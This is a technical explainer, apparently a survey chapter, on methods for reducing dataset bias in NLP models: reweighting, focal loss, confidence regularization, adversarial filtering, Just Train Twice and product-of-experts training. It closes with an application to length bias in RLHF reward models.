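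Neither repair deals with mislabelled examples, and BiasEnsemble may well make the problem worse. Its filter removes examples that the five bias models can't confidently classify correctly, which will include most of those with wrong labels. The final bias model never trains on these examples, so it can't memorise them and its loss on them stays high. The main model therefore keeps giving them a large weight until the end of training.

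## Down-weighting, dropping and softening the flagged examples

The first stage gives every training example a number $p_b$, the bias model's probability for the correct label. An example is flagged if its $p_b$ is near 1. In the second stage, a developer can give flagged examples less weight, drop them, or keep them with softer labels that train the main model to be less confident on them.

### Example reweighting

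Clark and colleagues used the simplest rule as a baseline for their main method, the product of experts. It multiplies each example's loss by $1 - p_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_b)\,\log p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the main model's probability for the correct label.

In a two-class task, the bias model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) might be 3 higher for the correct label than for the wrong one in one example, the same for both labels in a second, and 3 lower for the correct label in a third. If the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each correct label a probability $p_d$ of 0.5, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the main model's logit for the correct label is $p_d - 1$, so its size is 0.5 for all three examples. Reweighting changes these sizes as follows.

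| Example | $p_b$ | Weight | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias model confidently right | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Bias model undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bias model confidently wrong | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.476 |

The third example now has 20 times as much influence on the main model as the first. Down-weighting shrinks a flagged example's gradient but doesn't change its direction, so the main model still learns from it whatever predicts its label, including the cue, only more slowly.

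The effect of down-weighting depends on how the weights add up over a dataset. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs follow the word-overlap rule and 261 break it. If the bias model gave each rule-following pair a $p_b$ of 0.953 and each exception 0.047, the rule-following pairs would have a total weight of about 101 and the exceptions about 249. An eight-to-one majority for the rule would become more than two to one against it. A main model trained this way could learn the reverse of the rule, as one did in Sanh and colleagues' work.

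Implementations differ in whether they normalize the weights within each batch. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights, so only the relative weights within a batch matter. If a batch contained only the three examples above, they would supply 3%, 33% and 64% of the total weight. Without the division, a batch with many flagged examples also produces a smaller update.

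Their experiments also show that the effect of reweighting depends on which bias the bias model captures. They trained three bias models for MNLI, one on word overlap, one on the hypothesis alone and one on sentence lengths, and reweighted the data with each. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 63.8% to 69.2% with the overlap weights and to 65.7% with the hypothesis-only weights, but fell to 56.9% with the length weights. On pairs where the wording of the hypothesis is misleading, the overlap weights lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.6%. HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

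Multiplying the three weights together did even worse on HANS, at 54.6%. An example then keeps a high weight only if all three bias models fail on it, and such examples are presumably few and unusual.

### Debiased focal loss

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* adds an exponent to the weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - p_{b,i}\right)^{\gamma}\,\log p_{d,i}$$

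The formula adapts focal loss, an earlier loss for a single classifier, which gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. Debiased focal loss sets the weight from the bias model's probability instead. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the ordinary loss, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is example reweighting. The paper sets $\gamma$ to 2 throughout and doesn't tune it. The gradients in the example above then become about 0.001, 0.125 and 0.454, so the confidently wrong example's gradient is about 400 times as large as the flagged one's.

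On FEVER, with a bias model that reads only the claim, the loss raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5% to 64.0% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 86.0% to 83.1%. In this version, the two models train at the same time. The bias model's own loss doesn't update any layers they share, which keeps the main model from learning the cue through them. With several known biases, the method averages the bias models' raw scores before computing the weight. Averaging is milder than multiplying weights, because one confident bias model can't remove an example on its own.

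Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, reimplemented the loss with TinyBERT as the bias model. They tested it on HANS pairs where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words and doesn't follow from it. Across five runs, accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviation for ordinary training was 19 points, but accuracy also rose from 6.5% to 45.9% on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. Training both models at once gave similar accuracy on the first kind of pair (74.0%) and somewhat higher accuracy on the second (57.6%).

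They then tested whether the main model still represents the cue internally. They trained a linear classifier on the model's representation of each pair to tell whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They scored it by how much the representation compresses the yes-or-no answers, and a higher compression ratio means the cue is easier to extract. The ratio was 1.9 for BERT before training on MNLI, 3.2 after ordinary training and 4.8 after training with debiased focal loss. It also rose as they increased $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

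Heavier down-weighting did not stop the model from detecting word overlap. A plausible reason is that the examples with the most weight are those that break the rule, and a model has to detect the overlap to treat them as exceptions. Mendelson and Belinkov don't regard this as necessarily harmful, but conclude that less biased predictions are poor evidence of less biased representations.

### Confidence regularization

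To avoid losing the valid features in flagged examples, *Mind the Trade-off* proposes keeping every example at full weight and changing the label instead. The method needs a third model, a teacher with the same architecture as the main model, which first trains on the whole dataset in the ordinary way (at the cost of another full training run). For each example, the teacher produces a probability $p_{t,j}$ for every label $j$. The method then flattens these probabilities according to $p_b$:

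$$S_j = \frac{p_{t,j}^{\,1-p_b}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k}^{\,1-p_b}}$$

$K$ is the number of labels. The main model trains to reproduce the flattened probabilities, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_j \log p_{d,j}$$

where $p_{d,j}$ is the main model's probability for label $j$. If $p_b$ is 0, the teacher's output stays as it is. As $p_b$ approaches 1, every label's target approaches $1/K$.

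Suppose the teacher gives the correct one of three labels a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With $p_b = 0.047$ the target for the correct label is 0.89, with $p_b = 0.5$ it is 0.68, and with $p_b = 0.953$ it is 0.36, barely above a third. The ranking of the labels never changes, so a main model that matches even the flattest target still picks the right answer, but with low confidence.

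Softening differs most from reweighting once the main model has become confident. Suppose the main model gives the correct label of a heavily flagged example a probability of 0.90. Reweighting still pushes that probability up, but only slightly, with a gradient of about 0.005. Confidence regularization pushes it down with a gradient of about 0.54, the difference between 0.90 and the softened target of 0.36. Softening therefore trains the model to be less confident whenever the cue is present.

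With a bias model built on word overlap, the method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on the MNLI development set at 84.3%. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the MNLI set also shrank from 9.0 points to 5.4. The method has no setting like $\gamma$ to choose, which helps when a challenge set has no development data to tune on.

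Some of the gain doesn't depend on identifying bias. *Mind the Trade-off* reports a version in which the main model learns from the teacher's unflattened probabilities, without a bias model. HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4%, accounting for 3.3 of the 8 points gained. Another version used the flattened probability of the correct label as an ordinary example weight and reached 65.3%. Imitating a teacher seems to help somewhat by itself, and flattening the teacher's output seems to help more.

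The method works less well when most of the data are flagged. On Quora Question Pairs, a word-overlap model solves almost 80% of the training examples, and for 53% of them $p_b$ is above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most targets end up close to uniform, so the main model gets little information about the right answer. Its accuracy on ordinary duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On the PAWS pairs that aren't paraphrases, accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while a product of experts reached 49.9%.

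### Adversarial filtering

The harshest option is to give flagged examples a weight of zero. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", to remove easy items from a new dataset of commonsense problems. Earlier filters of this kind had to retrain a large model in every round. AFLite computes a large model's internal features for each example once, then trains only simple classifiers on those features.

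Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to existing datasets. For SNLI they proceeded as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on a random 10% of the data, discard that 10%, and use the model to compute features for the rest.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into 50,000 for training and the rest for testing, train a linear classifier on the features, and record its predictions on the test part. Do this 64 times with new splits.
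3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as each scores at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach that score or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The predictability score has much the same role as $p_b$. Like the bias model of Utama and colleagues, the classifiers make predictions only for examples they haven't trained on. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left, against 62.6% after repeated cuts, so the single pass had left more of the predictable examples in place.

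They first tested the filter on artificial data, points in concentric circles that a linear classifier can't separate. They gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. On the most clearly separated circles, the filter removed this shortcut and left the task mostly intact. A linear classifier's score fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing, while the score of a non-linear classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

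On SNLI it's harder to say what the filter removes. It discarded a pair whose premise describes a dog catching a treat and whose hypothesis describes a cat not catching one, which looks like an example of the negation cue. But it also discarded a pair in which a man in an apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." That inference is valid, and a model could easily get it right through either sound reasoning or a shortcut. The filter kept a pair that equates throwing tomatoes with a food fight.

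Human accuracy suggests that filtering also removes easy but valid examples. On the most heavily filtered version of SNLI, which keeps 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, and RoBERTa's fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The lower scores come from filtered test data, so they show that the remaining examples are harder, not that filtering made the model worse on ordinary ones.

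To test whether filtering makes models more robust, Le Bras and colleagues removed fewer examples, keeping 182,000, and compared this set with a random subset of the same size. The table shows RoBERTa's percentage accuracy on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule.

| Training data | Words in any order | Unbroken run of words | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
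| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Removing the most predictable two thirds of the data helps, even though removing the same amount at random hurts. The benefit is mostly limited to HANS. On hand-written tests of other kinds of reasoning, the two models scored similarly, and the filtered one was worse on sentences whose meaning depends on who did what to whom (69.9% against 72.6%).

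Dropping data clearly hurt performance on images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size and used it to train EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the classifier scored 10.4%, which was better than the 8.5% it scored after training on a random 40% but far below the 20.6% it scored after training on the full dataset. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models can tolerate losing data because they already have knowledge from pre-training.

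### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, the 2021 method of Liu and colleagues, keeps all the data and treats the bias model's output as a plain right or wrong:

1. Train a model on the full dataset with the ordinary loss, and stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
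4. Train a second model on the new set with the ordinary loss.

The error set clearly separates a briefly trained model's correct answers from its errors even when the model has low confidence in both, whereas weights of $1 - p_b$ do not.

Repeating an example $\lambda$ times has the same effect on the objective as multiplying its loss by $\lambda$. Although the method raises the weight of errors where the others lower the weight of successes, the two come to the same thing:

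$$\lambda\sum_{E}\ell + \sum_{\text{not }E}\ell \;=\; \lambda\left(\sum_{E}\ell + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{\text{not }E}\ell\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The factor in front of the bracket scales the whole loss without moving its minimum, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. With $\lambda = 100$, the method in effect gives every correctly classified example a weight of 0.01. The practical difference is that the copies make each pass over the data longer.

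Liu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. They also used the CivilComments dataset, where each group combines a toxicity label with the demographic group a comment mentions. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Ordinary, average / worst group | Just Train Twice, average / worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
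|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 2 | 6 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, the method closes three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, but only about half of it on MNLI. Its worst-group accuracy was also 2.4 to 10.5 points higher than that of Learning from Failure across all four datasets. Average accuracy fell on every dataset compared with ordinary training, by as much as 7.6 points on CelebA.

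The makeup of the error set explains some of these differences. On Waterbirds, the set contains 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where ordinary training does worst, and they make up 19.1% of the set. These figures imply an error set of about 260 images. With 100 copies of each, these images make up about 85% of an epoch in the second run. On MNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word make up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1% of the data. The first model got roughly three pairs in ten wrong, and most of those errors had little to do with negation.

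Roughly half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, even though their background suggests the correct label. These images make up only about 22% of the training data, so they are 2.4 times as common in the error set. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are the rarer class, so the first model tends to guess "landbird". When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's success comes from correcting an imbalance between labels.

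On CivilComments, upweighting the error set may do little more than rebalance the labels. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the data, whichever group they mention, and non-toxic comments are almost absent from it. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels alone does about as well on this dataset as group DRO.

The particular images in the error set hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86%. How often the set is updated matters more. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they recomputed the set from the second model's errors every 10 epochs, 72.1% when they did so every 20 epochs, and 88.6% when they did so every 50.

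Choosing the settings without group labels in the validation set reduces worst-group accuracy even more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Tuning for average accuracy lowered it on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%, which is below the 47.2% that ordinary training reached when Liu and colleagues tuned it for the worst group. Learning from Failure dropped further, from 77.2% to 24.4%.

Tuning for average performance tends to select longer training and weaker regularization (the penalty on large parameters that keeps a network from fitting every example). This probably cancels the effect of the weights, which can shape what a model learns only while it still makes errors on the weighted examples. Once a network has memorized an example and gives its label a probability of 0.999, the gradient is about 0.001, and a weight of 100 raises it only to 0.1.

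The labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough for 86.9% accuracy on the worst group, though half that number gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images did as well as the full validation set of nearly 20,000.

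## Training the main model in a product of experts

Reweighting uses only the bias model's probability for the correct label, whereas a product of experts combines the bias model's probabilities for all the labels with the main model's. Geoffrey Hinton described products of experts in 2002 as a general way of combining models. In 2019, Clark and colleagues applied the idea to dataset bias, as did He, Zha and Wang in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*.

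The second stage starts from a bias model whose parameters no longer change. For each training example, it multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

For label $k$, $p_k$ is the main model's probability, $b_k$ is the bias model's, and $\hat p_k$ is the combined probability. The loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, $-\log \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Training updates only the main model's parameters, and at test time the main model predicts alone. Sanh and colleagues add the two models' logits instead of their log-probabilities, which gives the same result because a model's logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant that all labels share.

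Suppose the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 because the words overlap, and the main model still gives the three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is then also 0.90 for entailment. If entailment is correct, the loss is only 0.11, against 1.10 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from the example. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is 3.00, and the main model has to correct the bias model's mistake.

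### The derivation

Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting each input $x$ into two views. One, $x^b$, contains the features the bias model uses. The other, $x^{-b}$, contains all the remaining information. For a label $c$ they write:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c \mid x) &= p(c \mid x^b, x^{-b}) && (1)\\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) && (2)\\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; p(x^b \mid c) && (3)\\
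&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)\, p(x^b)}{p(c)} && (4)\\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\; \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)} && (5)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 splits the input. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule with $x^{-b}$ held fixed and drops a factor that is the same for every label. Line 3 makes the only real assumption, that the two views are conditionally independent given the label. This means that among examples with the same label, the cue gives no information about the rest of the input. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again to get $p(c \mid x^b)$, which a bias model can estimate, and line 5 drops $p(x^b)$ because it doesn't depend on the label.

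The remaining factor, $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, is the useful one, but nobody can train a model on $x^{-b}$ directly, because word overlap, for example, can't be removed from a pair of sentences without changing the pair. Clark and colleagues therefore take the bias factor from an already trained model and train the product to predict the label, hoping that the main model will learn the other factor.

In practice they also leave out the division by $p(c)$, the overall frequency of each label. This makes no difference on MNLI, where the labels are about equally common. For reading comprehension, their bias model can't easily learn label frequencies, and for questions about images, they want the main model to ignore how common an answer is. The omission does matter on an unbalanced dataset. If 80% of examples have label A and the bias model reflects that, a main model that learns its part perfectly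 will give A a probability of only 0.5 when the rest of the input is uninformative.

He et al. make the same independence assumption and give a reason to want the second factor. They assume that only $p(y \mid b(x))$, the distribution of labels given the biased features, changes between training and test data, while the way the rest of the input depends on the label stays the same. If so, only the main model's part carries over to new data.

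The independence assumption can't be strictly true of text, though. If a contradiction contains "never", the premise probably asserts that something happens, so the cue carries information about the rest of the pair.

### What the main model learns at the optimum

The two-class case shows what the main model ends up with. Let $w$ be the bias model's logit for the positive class and $m$ the main model's. The combined probability is $\sigma(m + w)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. Cross-entropy is lowest when the combined probability equals the true one, so with enough data and a flexible enough network the main model's logit is

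$$m^*(x) = \log\frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=0 \mid x)} - w(x)$$

The first term is the full log-odds of the label given the whole input. The main model learns this minus the log-odds that the bias model already supplies. If the whole input makes entailment 99 times as likely as the alternative, and the cue alone makes it 9 times as likely, the main model's odds are 11 to 1. If the rest of the input adds nothing to the cue, the main model's odds are even. The formula subtracts the bias model's entire contribution, including that of any valid features it has learned.

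He and colleagues call this "fitting the residual". In regression, a residual is what remains of the target after subtracting a first model's prediction. They do the same with classifier scores: train the biased classifier $f_s$, freeze it, and train $f_d$ so that the sum $f_s + f_d$ predicts the label. With cross-entropy this is exactly the product of experts. They also rewrite the loss to show how it differs from the ordinary one:

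$$-\log \hat p_y = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k - \log b_y$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the last is fixed because the bias model is frozen. The middle term penalises the main model more the more its predictions overlap with the bias model's. If the bias model's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum in this term is 0.815 for a main model with identical probabilities and 0.333 for one that gives all three classes equal probability.

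If the bias model is overconfident, the formula for $m^*$ can make the main model overcorrect. Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time and the bias model gives the cue's label a probability of 95%. On an input where the cue is the only information, the true odds are 4 to 1 and the bias model's are 19 to 1, so the formula gives the main model odds of 4 to 19. The main model would then give the cue's label a probability of 17%, in effect learning the rule in reverse. Utama and colleagues' bias models are deliberately overconfident, so using them in a product can cause this overcorrection. The same effect may have contributed to the reversed overlap rule that Sanh and colleagues got with their largest bias model.

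Yet a product of experts with Utama and colleagues' own bias model didn't reverse the rule. The main model still scored 86% on the half of HANS where word overlap gives the right answer. One likely reason is that real training doesn't end at this optimum. The logits of large networks keep growing after the networks have fitted nearly all their training examples, and subtracting 3 from a very large logit makes little difference. In such networks, the bias model presumably affects the main model by changing the gradients during training.

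### The gradient, compared with a fixed weight

For a positive example, Sanh and colleagues write the two-class loss and its derivative with respect to the main model's logit as

$$\mathcal{L} = -(m+w) + \log\left(1 + e^{m+w}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m+w) - 1$$

When the main model favors neither class ($m = 0$), the derivative is about −0.047 if the bias model is confidently right ($w = 3$), −0.5 if it favors neither class ($w = 0$) and −0.953 if it is confidently wrong ($w = -3$). These are twice the gradients that example reweighting gives here, so at the start of training the two methods give the examples the same relative weights. The methods diverge as $m$ moves away from 0. The table gives the size of the gradient under each method.

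| Bias model | Main model | Product of experts | Reweighting by $1 - p_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right ($w = 3$) | Wrong ($m = -3$) | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| Confidently right | Undecided ($m = 0$) | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Confidently right | Right ($m = 3$) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Undecided ($w = 0$) | Wrong | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| Undecided | Undecided | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Undecided | Right | 0.047 | 0.024 |
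| Confidently wrong ($w = -3$) | Wrong | 0.998 | 0.907 |
| Confidently wrong | Undecided | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| Confidently wrong | Right | 0.500 | 0.045 |

Sanh and colleagues distinguish three cases by how certain the bias model is and whether it is correct. If it is certain and incorrect, the main model keeps receiving a sizeable gradient even after it classifies the example correctly, which pushes its logit high enough to outweigh the bias model's mistake. If the bias model is uncertain, training proceeds as usual. If it is certain and correct, the gradient shrinks early, and for a very high $w$ the example has almost no effect. They checked that MNLI contains examples of all three kinds. Examples of the first kind matter most, because without them nothing would push the main model away from the cue.

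Reweighting multiplies the ordinary gradient by a fixed weight, while in a product of experts the bias model's logit shifts the point at which the gradient approaches zero. The difference is largest in the first and last rows of the table, which cover an exception that the main model already gets right and a flagged example that it gets badly wrong. In both cases, the product gives a gradient about 11 times as large as reweighting does. A product of experts mostly ignores flagged examples unless the main model contradicts their labels, in which case it corrects the model.

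That pull may explain a result from He and colleagues. They built a bias model from hand-picked features such as shared words, and compared training in a product of experts with deleting every training example the bias model classified correctly. They tested BERT on the HANS pairs whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words in any order, and measured F1, which combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that label. After deletion, F1 was 66.0 for non-entailment but only 10.0 for entailment, because the model learned from the remaining examples to predict non-entailment for overlapping pairs. With the product of experts, F1 was 70.9 for non-entailment and 77.4 for entailment.

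A fixed weight also does not depend on how the bias model divides its probability among the wrong labels. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this matters by adding a token to each MNLI hypothesis that named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mainly helped rule out one label. The bias model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example. The $1 - p_b$ weights were therefore almost equal, and reweighting differed little from ordinary training. On test data with random tokens, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training, 77.3% for the product, and 78.9% for a model trained on data with random tokens.

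In the extreme case, training in a product of experts amounts to deleting the biased examples. He et al. point out that if the bias model is perfectly right on the biased examples and undecided on the rest, the biased examples have no gradient and the others have their usual one. If the cue gives away the label of every training example, the main model has nothing left to learn from. They tested a milder case by putting a word that names a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis and using a hypothesis-only bias model. When the word was correct in 90% of the training examples and random in the test data, ordinary models lost about 20 points. Models trained in a product lost at most about 5 points, whichever proportion of correct words they tried.

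### Learning how far to trust the bias model

The independence assumption fails if the main model can tell when the bias model is likely to be wrong. To create this situation, Clark and colleagues added two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the examples, the first token matched the label nine times out of ten and the second token was 0. In the other 20%, the first token was random and the second was 1. The bias model used only the first token, while the main model had access to both.

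Averaged over both cases, the first token is right about 79% of the time, which is roughly what the bias model would learn. When the second token is 1, however, the first token carries no information about the label, so the main model has to cancel the bias model's prediction by lowering the probability of the label the token names. The formula for the optimum implies that on such an example, if the rest of the sentence pair is uninformative, the main model would give that label a probability of only about 6% instead of 33%. In the experiment, it gave that label 22.5% on average, which is also below 33%, as predicted, though the sentences themselves are informative too.

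Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the model adjust how much the bias model counts for each input:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\,\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{softplus}(v \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer for input $x$, and $v$ is a vector trained along with the other parameters. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps the multiplier positive. With $g(x) = 1$ this is the plain product. On the two-token data, $g$ went to 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The average probability for the token's label became 34.5%, almost exactly what an unbiased model should give it. Test accuracy rose to 75.8%, from 71.9% with the plain product.

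With this extra freedom, training may fail to remove the bias. In the two-class case, the main model's optimal logit is now the full log-odds minus $g(x)\,w(x)$, so the main model can make up for any value of $g$ by changing its own logit. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same whether $g$ is 2 or 0. If $g$ is 0, the bias model has no effect and the main model learns the cue as usual. On a reading comprehension test with misleading sentences added to the passages, $g$ averaged 0.13 and the F1 score was 42.3, no better than the 42.5 from ordinary training.

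To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \beta\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $g$ lowers the penalty because it sharpens the bias model's predictions. On the reading comprehension test, $g$ rose to 5.16, enough to turn a 60–40 prediction into 89–11, and the score rose to 51.8, compared with 47.2 for the plain product.

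The penalty also helped on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images in which the most common answers differ between training and test data. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the product, 48.7% with the learned-mixin and 52.1% with the learned-mixin and penalty. $g$ was higher when the bias model was more reliable. It was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the bias model's guess of "no" is reasonable, and 0 for "Is this a photo or painting?" But on HANS, the plain product did best of the three methods, with BERT scoring 67.9% against 66.2% for the learned-mixin with the penalty.

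Clark and colleagues had no suitable development data for choosing $\beta$, so they chose it on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Their chosen values range from 0.005 to 2. Someone facing an unfamiliar bias would have little idea where in that range to start, and the method's best reported gains depend on choosing $\beta$ well.

### Training both models at once

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* drops the separate first stage for both its product of experts and its debiased focal loss. The bias model is an extra branch on top of the main model. The branch minimises the cross-entropy of its own predictions without updating any layers it shares with the main model. The main model minimises the cross-entropy of the product of the two models' predictions.

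On FEVER, joint training of a product raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy. On HANS, joint training gained 4.4 points, while Clark and colleagues' two-stage version gained 5.5 over their own baseline. Joint training is more convenient, but the branch's predictions are close to uniform at first, so the main model receives almost ordinary gradients and could pick up some of the cue before the branch does. The similar results suggest that this matters little when the branch uses a few simple features that it can learn quickly.

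A product of experts can also be extended to several known biases by adding the log-probabilities of several bias models. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* combined a hypothesis-only model with a word-overlap model and reached 68.0% accuracy on HANS, slightly above the 66.3% with the overlap model alone. In their comparison of debiasing strategies, Liu and colleagues added a third model based on sentence lengths, and accuracy on HANS fell to 61.5%, below both the 71.0% with the overlap model alone and the 63.8% with ordinary training.

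The length model may be part of the problem, since it lowered HANS accuracy to 59.5% on its own. Adding log-probabilities also assumes that the bias models draw on independent evidence. If two of them respond to the same cue and each assigns a label 80% probability, their product assigns it 94%, and the main model then overcorrects for the cue.

### A 2026 study that uses the name loosely

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on the full SNLI dataset of 549,367 pairs. The bias model had the same architecture and was trained on the same pairs, but received only the hypothesis from each. The debiased model scored 89.1% on the ordinary test set, against 89.3% for standard training. The share of the main model's predictions that match the bias model's, which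 Mathew calls bias agreement, fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply any predictions. It weights each example's ordinary loss by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\,\lambda} + \epsilon}, \qquad \lambda = 1.5$$

where $c_i$ is the bias model's highest probability for any label, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the weights are relative to their average. This is a form of example reweighting, and an odd one, because $c_i$ is high whether the bias model is confidently right or confidently wrong. Examples on which the cue misleads therefore lose influence as well. In a real product of experts they have the most.

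*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, also describes products of experts as down-weighting the examples that a bias model predicts confidently. This is a fair description of early training on examples the bias model gets right, but it omits what happens on those it gets wrong.

There are other reasons not to rely on Mathew's figures. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure can't be right if all the results come from the same test set. Two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be correct, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the examples, which is more than the reported 45%. The lower figure is consistent with 45% agreement, which would then be a good result, since even a model that was always correct would agree with the bias model 45.8% of the time. But 45.8% is far below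 the 67% that Gururangan and colleagues got from SNLI hypotheses with a simple text classifier, which suggests that the bias model was poorly trained.

The listed weights don't match the formula either. With $\lambda = 1.5$, an example with a confidence of 0.38 should get about 3.7 times the weight of one with 0.91, but the paper's values, 2.74 and 0.27, differ by a factor of ten. The paper labels its comparison of $\lambda$ values "simulated". On 150 test pairs with both negation and high word overlap, the debiased model scored 82.7% against 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The study provides weak evidence for this kind of reweighting and none about products of experts.

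### Reward models and the length of answers

The idea has had a second life in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has marked the better one. The usual loss treats the difference between two scores as a logit, so that answer A beats answer B with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. This is two-class classification, and a product of experts simply adds the two models' score differences:

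$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\big[r_m(A) - r_m(B)\big] + \big[r_b(A) - r_b(B)\big]\Big)$$

$r_m$ is the main model's score and $r_b$ is the bias model's. If length alone leads people to prefer the longer answer 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and everything about a particular pair, including length, makes that preference 75% likely (odds of 3 to 1), then the main model supplies the remaining factor of 2, which is odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

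Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used this approach because reward models tend to score longer answers higher. Their main model has 7 billion parameters, while their bias model has 560 million and uses a higher learning rate. They add random noise to the bias model's word representations, which blurs an answer's meaning but leaves its length intact. Both models train together, and only the main one supplies rewards afterwards. The paper's formula takes the logarithm of each model's reward instead of adding score differences, which can't be meant literally because rewards can be negative.

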